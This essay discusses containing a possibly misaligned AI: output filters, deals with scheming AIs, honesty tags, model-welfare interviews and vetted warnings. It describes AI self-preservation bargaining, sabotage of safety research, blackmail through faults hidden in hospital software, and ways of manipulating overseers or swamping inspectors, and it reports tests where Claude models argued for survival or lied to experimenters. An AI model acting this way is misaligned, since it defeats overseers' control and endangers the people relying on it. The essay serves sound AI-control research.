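The laboratory has to separate people as well as sort questions by topic, because an AI can put an offer about its release into a report on drugs. Scientists with no say over the AI's access can read screened reports, but the few people who do have a say should read none of its prose. The scientists could still pass on an offer, so those few people should take requests from them only in a fixed form.

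People should write the list of restricted decisions in advance and without the AI's advice, since the AI would benefit if they classed an important decision as routine. The list should include any change to the filter. A 30-day delay before any loosening of the filter takes effect would make it harder for a manager facing a deadline to switch the filter off, although the same manager might be able to repeal the delay.

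This arrangement leaves ordinary work less protected. An AI could still steer hundreds of small choices in its own favour, or build a fault into a hospital's software that would give it leverage later. The arrangement also needs enough staff for two separate groups. In a company of five people, the engineer who reads the AI's reports may be the only person who knows how to change its permissions.

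## What is lost when honest offers and warnings are blocked too?

Suppose an oracle writes, "Don't replace me with the new model. It hides its failures in your safety tests, and I'll show you how if you promise to keep a copy of me." This is an offer, so a filter that works as designed will block it, though it may be the most useful thing the oracle ever writes. Without the request to keep a copy, the message would be a plain warning, but a cautious filter might block that too.

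Some researchers think developers should invite such offers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues for bargaining with misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with aims their developers didn't intend, while the AIs are still too weak to seize power.

### What an AI could sell

In Redwood Research's imagined example, a laboratory in March 2028 has an AI that does nearly all its software engineering. The AI is misaligned but sees no realistic chance of taking control, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. The laboratory never finds out. In December it deploys a stronger AI, also misaligned, which does take control. If the laboratory had made a deal with the first AI, it might have learned in time that its methods were failing.

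The most valuable thing a contained AI could offer is evidence of its own misalignment, because operators can often check it immediately. It could also report security flaws, give honest strategic advice, stop sabotaging research, or promise not to seize power.

The AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. It expects a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may not share its aims. It can make an agreement with people, but not with a successor that doesn't exist yet. Redwood Research is considering AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. If such an AI were offered 5% of what it wanted and thought it had a 50% chance of receiving it, the deal would be worth 2.5% to it, which is better than a 1% chance of everything. An AI with modest wants, such as not having to process certain inputs, would take far less to satisfy.

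In the proposed arrangement, the laboratory donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, within the law and without endangering people. The AI can spend some of the money once the laboratory has verified that the AI kept part of its side of the bargain. The rest stays invested until better tools can establish whether the AI kept its word. The laboratory pays only if the AI was scheming (secretly working against its developers), because otherwise a harmless model could collect the money by agreeing to a deal it had no means of carrying out.

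### A rough estimate of the benefit

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, has estimated how much an ambitious version of this would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He assumes that a developer publicly promises 10% of its equity to pay AIs and later leads the field.

| Step in the estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that the promise changes a misaligned AI's mind about cooperating | 15% |
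| Allowance for other AIs that might have cooperated anyway | × 50% |
| Fall in the risk of takeover if an AI cooperates | × 17 percentage points |
| Chance that AIs are misaligned and hide it | × 20% |
| Allowance for developers discovering the problem some other way | × 55% |
| Overall fall in the risk of takeover | 0.14 percentage points |

The 17 points come from a scenario in which takeover is otherwise about 50% likely. Finnveden gives a one-in-three chance that people would find an AI's confession convincing, and estimates that the risk would fall by 20 points if they did. He adds a further 10-point reduction for the AI's help with tasks such as monitoring other models.

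These are guesses, and Finnveden advises against taking them at face value. He also leaves out the cost of keeping the promises and any harm an AI might do while bargaining. By his figure, opening a channel for deals would do more harm than good if it raised the overall risk of takeover by more than 0.14 points. Only a misaligned AI is likely to abuse the channel, so that equals 0.7 points in the 20% of cases where the AI is misaligned and hiding it. Unrestricted text sent to people who could release the AI might easily add that much risk, but a narrow channel might not.

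### Why a deal might fail

The chance of a deal depends roughly on the product of four things: how much the AI gains, how much people gain, how much the AI trusts people, and how much people trust the AI. If any of these is close to zero, a deal is very unlikely.

The gains could be small if AI improves in large jumps. A laboratory might go from a model it can easily control without paying it to one so powerful that it would refuse any offer the laboratory could afford. People might also dismiss an AI's confession as one more strange output from a chatbot. If an AI wants something very cheap, its developer arguably ought to provide it unconditionally, which leaves less to trade.

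The AI has little reason to trust people because it can't own property or enforce a contract. A laboratory could put money in an account for it, get its help, and take the money back. The AI usually forgets a negotiation when the conversation ends, while the operators keep a record. Even asking about terms is risky for the AI, because the laboratory may learn that the AI has something to confess and retrain it.

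People can make up for distrust by offering more, but they soon have to give up a lot. In one of Finnveden's examples, people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the AI discounts the offer by another half because it can't be sure of its evidence, the offer is worth only 12.5% of all future resources to it.

Operators also have reasons to distrust the AI. They can't easily check a promise to work as hard as possible or never to seize power, so it is better for them to trade for evidence they can verify immediately.

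Even if both sides want a deal, the people negotiating may lack the authority to make one. An outside research group can't promise that a developer will keep a model running, and a company can't commit its government or future generations. The negotiators could bring in more parties, but each would be another person for the AI to influence.

### How could an AI know that an offer is genuine?

Developers choose what an AI learns and routinely test it in invented situations. An AI offered money for a confession could reasonably suspect another test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, said that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs have reason to be wary.

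Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three remedies. Developers would never deceive an AI about deals, would always tell the truth in messages containing a special string of characters, and would compensate any AI that is harmed by helping them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these into rules that a company could adopt.

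Under the draft, a developer chooses a pair of "honesty tags" and promises not to lie intentionally in any text between them. The developer trains its models to recognise the exact tags and removes them from any text that outside users enter. Only designated staff can use them. The developer logs each authorised use, and a compliance officer reviews the log every quarter and publishes a report. The training data includes internal records of how the policy works in practice, and the developer promises not to remove examples of violations.

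Staff could still test models in fictional situations without the tags. But they could not falsely offer to cooperate with a model that didn't know about the honesty policy. The company would also keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the records of deceptive tests so that it could compensate the models later.

Researchers would lose some information, because they learn about AI behaviour by trying many strange scenarios and would have to give up some that involve deals. Redwood Research considers these cases narrow enough that the loss is acceptable. Researchers could also still test deals by making real offers and honouring them.

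Forethought's draft leaves open how a company could change the policy and how binding each part would be, and on compensation it only states an intention. It also lets developers lie between the tags to a model that has to withstand any input, provided they have trained that model not to trust the tags. An AI might also suspect that the policy is fake. Forethought hopes that a capable AI could tell years of real public discussion from an invented record, or would think a company unlikely to go to the trouble of inventing one.

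Containment makes that harder, since an AI without internet access can't look for the discussion and has only the training data its developers chose. A cryptographic signature wouldn't obviously help, because Redwood Research knows of no scheme that a language model could check without external software, and the developers could tamper with that software.

An honesty policy is compatible with a strict output filter because the policy governs only what people tell the AI. Overseers could make a detailed, credible offer and accept only "yes" or "no" in reply.

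### Would deals invite blackmail?

Critics on research forums argue that a willingness to bargain would make blackmail more credible and give AIs more ways to manipulate people. One thinks people are very unlikely to bargain successfully with an adversary known to excel at manipulation, and expects them to feel most indebted to whichever models plead their case best. If laboratories treated bargaining as normal, a researcher might also strike a private deal. Another critic points out that an AI could claim to want something harmless, such as computing time for scientific simulations, and use the concession to improve its chances of taking over.

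Supporters reply that a developer with a misaligned AI is already in serious trouble. "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one," Salib told Transformer. Some would limit the danger by promising the AI rewards only in the distant future, after the risk of takeover has passed, so that it receives nothing it could use against people now. But an AI has the least reason to believe that kind of promise.

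The objection is stronger against paying an AI to stop sabotaging a laboratory's work than against buying evidence or research, which the laboratory would otherwise lack. Paying to end sabotage may amount to paying protection money, and an AI that expected the payment would have a reason to begin the sabotage. Laboratories could avoid this by refusing to pay for an end to any harm, but they would then give up some of the cooperation that Redwood Research hopes to buy.

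Payment for evidence can also backfire. Transformer suggests that if a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might learn to scheme and keep the evidence to sell. The developer could pay only for evidence of scheming that happened before it announced the reward, but later models might expect another amnesty. Salib raises the opposite problem. An AI that confesses invites its developers to alter it or withhold it from use, so it may end up worse off even if they honour the deal.

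### Should an AI be able to complain?

There is also a moral argument for listening, even if the overseers get nothing in return. If an AI has interests that matter, the people who decide what happens to it should hear about them. In the document describing the character it wants Claude to have, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, but takes the possibility seriously enough to be cautious.

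A complaint such as "Please stop giving me these tasks" is neither an offer nor a threat, since the AI attaches no condition to it. A precise filter would let it through, but a cruder one might block it. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't complain unless somebody asks the right question.

Anthropic says it will try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement and will seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. The company has not yet clarified which internal mechanisms Claude should use to raise concerns about its treatment. Some Claude models can end conversations with abusive users, which Anthropic describes as a precaution with little downside in case model welfare is possible.

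Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them and records their preferences about future models, without committing to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a model facing retirement. Anthropic then developed a standard procedure and published a support page. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. It said it would like to keep sharing its reflections publicly, and Anthropic gave it a blog.

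These requests were harmless, but Anthropic granted them without having promised anything in advance. An AI may therefore gain something from an interview even when nobody has agreed to bargain, if the people listening can grant its requests.

A channel for complaints might also make threats less common. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, and misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. More direct evidence comes from an experiment, described in Transformer, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object openly to tasks it disliked. In one version, an objection could come with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers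 did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment tested only one older model with a mild grievance, but if more capable models behave the same way, operators could get much of the benefit of a deal by hearing the models' objections.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs have no feelings or preferences. He accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning because it trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and people then take Claude's uncertainty as a sign that it might have an inner life. He also warns that an AI trained to think it may have rights could be impossible to control. If he is right, an outlet meant to reduce threats might encourage an AI to demand more.

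Suleyman argues for that prediction but offers no experiment that tests it. His complaint about circularity has better support, including from people who take model welfare seriously. The blogger thezvi, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, notes that recent Claude models warn Anthropic not to trust their self-reports. Early in Claude Opus 5.5's training, 40% of its responses weakly supported giving it a persistent memory. By the end, almost none supported memory for its own sake, so an interviewer would have heard different preferences at different stages of training.

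Pan argues that an AI can make deals whether or not it has any inner experience, as long as it acts as though it can. The moral argument for listening to the AI does require its words to reflect something real, and nobody yet knows how to check that. But this argument supports only a right to be heard, so operators can act on it without giving the AI access to anyone who controls its release.

### Letting the AI write to people who can't concede

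Operators could let the AI write freely to readers with no authority over it. Anthropic's interviews with models are similar, except that the company can also grant a model's requests. In a stricter version, readers would tell the overseers only whether the AI had sent a complaint, a confession or a warning. The overseers could then order an investigation without reading the AI's terms.

The readers would still face bribes and threats, as reviewers of blocked outputs do. Even a one-word category gives the AI some influence. If the overseers have decided that any confession will postpone the AI's replacement by three months, the AI can gain that time by confessing falsely. The overseers could avoid this by not changing their plans for the AI until investigators had confirmed the confession.

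### Bargaining from a menu

The operators and the AI can also make a deal by multiple choice. Suppose the operators list four kinds of evidence they would buy and eight prices for each, plus the option to refuse. The AI picks one of the 33 entries, so its answer carries about 5 bits. If every payment is in money, the operators learn little from the choice about what the AI ultimately wants. A program could act like Schelling's mediator and keep each side's price from the other.

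The AI can't use the menu to threaten a hospital or demand release, but it can still refuse every price and bargain through the quality of its work. Fixing the prices for a year at a time would weaken that tactic, although an AI with urgent evidence might then withhold it until the prices next change.

A misaligned AI could reveal itself just by negotiating. Suppose that 20% of AIs are misaligned, and that half of those would ask about prices, as would 5% of the rest. An AI that asks is then 71% likely to be misaligned, and its developer may retrain it without paying. One proposal is to instruct every AI to negotiate as though it were misaligned, so that asking reveals nothing and the AI exposes itself only by accepting a deal. The developer would lose a useful warning sign, and aligned AIs would have to imitate misaligned ones convincingly.

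### Offers that only people can make

Overseers could remove bargaining by publishing a standing offer. For example, they might promise an AI $1 million to spend on harmless causes if it submits convincing evidence that a model has hidden aims. The overseers decide in advance what they can afford and have the authority to give, and no message from the AI can change the terms.

A standing offer covers only the kinds of help that people thought to ask for. Finnveden suggests adding a general promise to compensate any AI that helps voluntarily, enough that it doesn't regret helping. But he points out that this could reward a ruthless AI more than one with scruples about harming people, because the ruthless AI gives up more by cooperating. In the worst case, an AI might deliberately make its own preferences more aggressive to get a larger reward.

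The evidence could also be a threat. An AI that proves it has hidden a fault in a hospital's software has shown that it can hurt patients, which an oracle would normally struggle to prove. Operators should send such evidence to engineers who can remove the fault but can't grant the AI anything, and tell the overseers only once the fault is gone.

### Checking warnings before they arrive

Operators could preserve honest warnings by having inspectors check them first. The AI would fill in a form naming the system at risk, the expected failure and the date. The inspectors, who would have no authority over the AI, would examine the system and report their findings to the overseers in their own words, leaving out any advice from the AI. This process would let through a true warning about a bridge and probably stop an invented story about a rival's virus.

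Checking stops false threats better than real ones. If the AI wrote a hospital's rota software to fail without it, inspectors will truthfully report that switching the AI off would disrupt the hospital. The overseers would then learn of the AI's threat from people they trust, which could make it more persuasive. Inspectors should also investigate who caused the fault and how engineers could repair it without the AI's help. If there is time, the inspectors could wait until the fault is repaired before telling anyone who decides the AI's future.

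An AI could also misuse its influence over what the inspectors examine. If they can check 10 warnings a week and it sends 200, the last will wait 20 weeks. It could bury an important warning among trivial ones, or keep the inspectors so busy with a rival model's faults that they have no time to find its own. A limit of 10 warnings a week would prevent flooding, but an honest AI with an eleventh warning would have to hold it back.

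Some warnings are impossible to check in time. If an AI predicts that its successor will behave well for five years and then turn against its operators, the inspectors can report only that they found no evidence. The operators could let such warnings through unchecked, but a hostile AI could make the same prediction to avoid being replaced.
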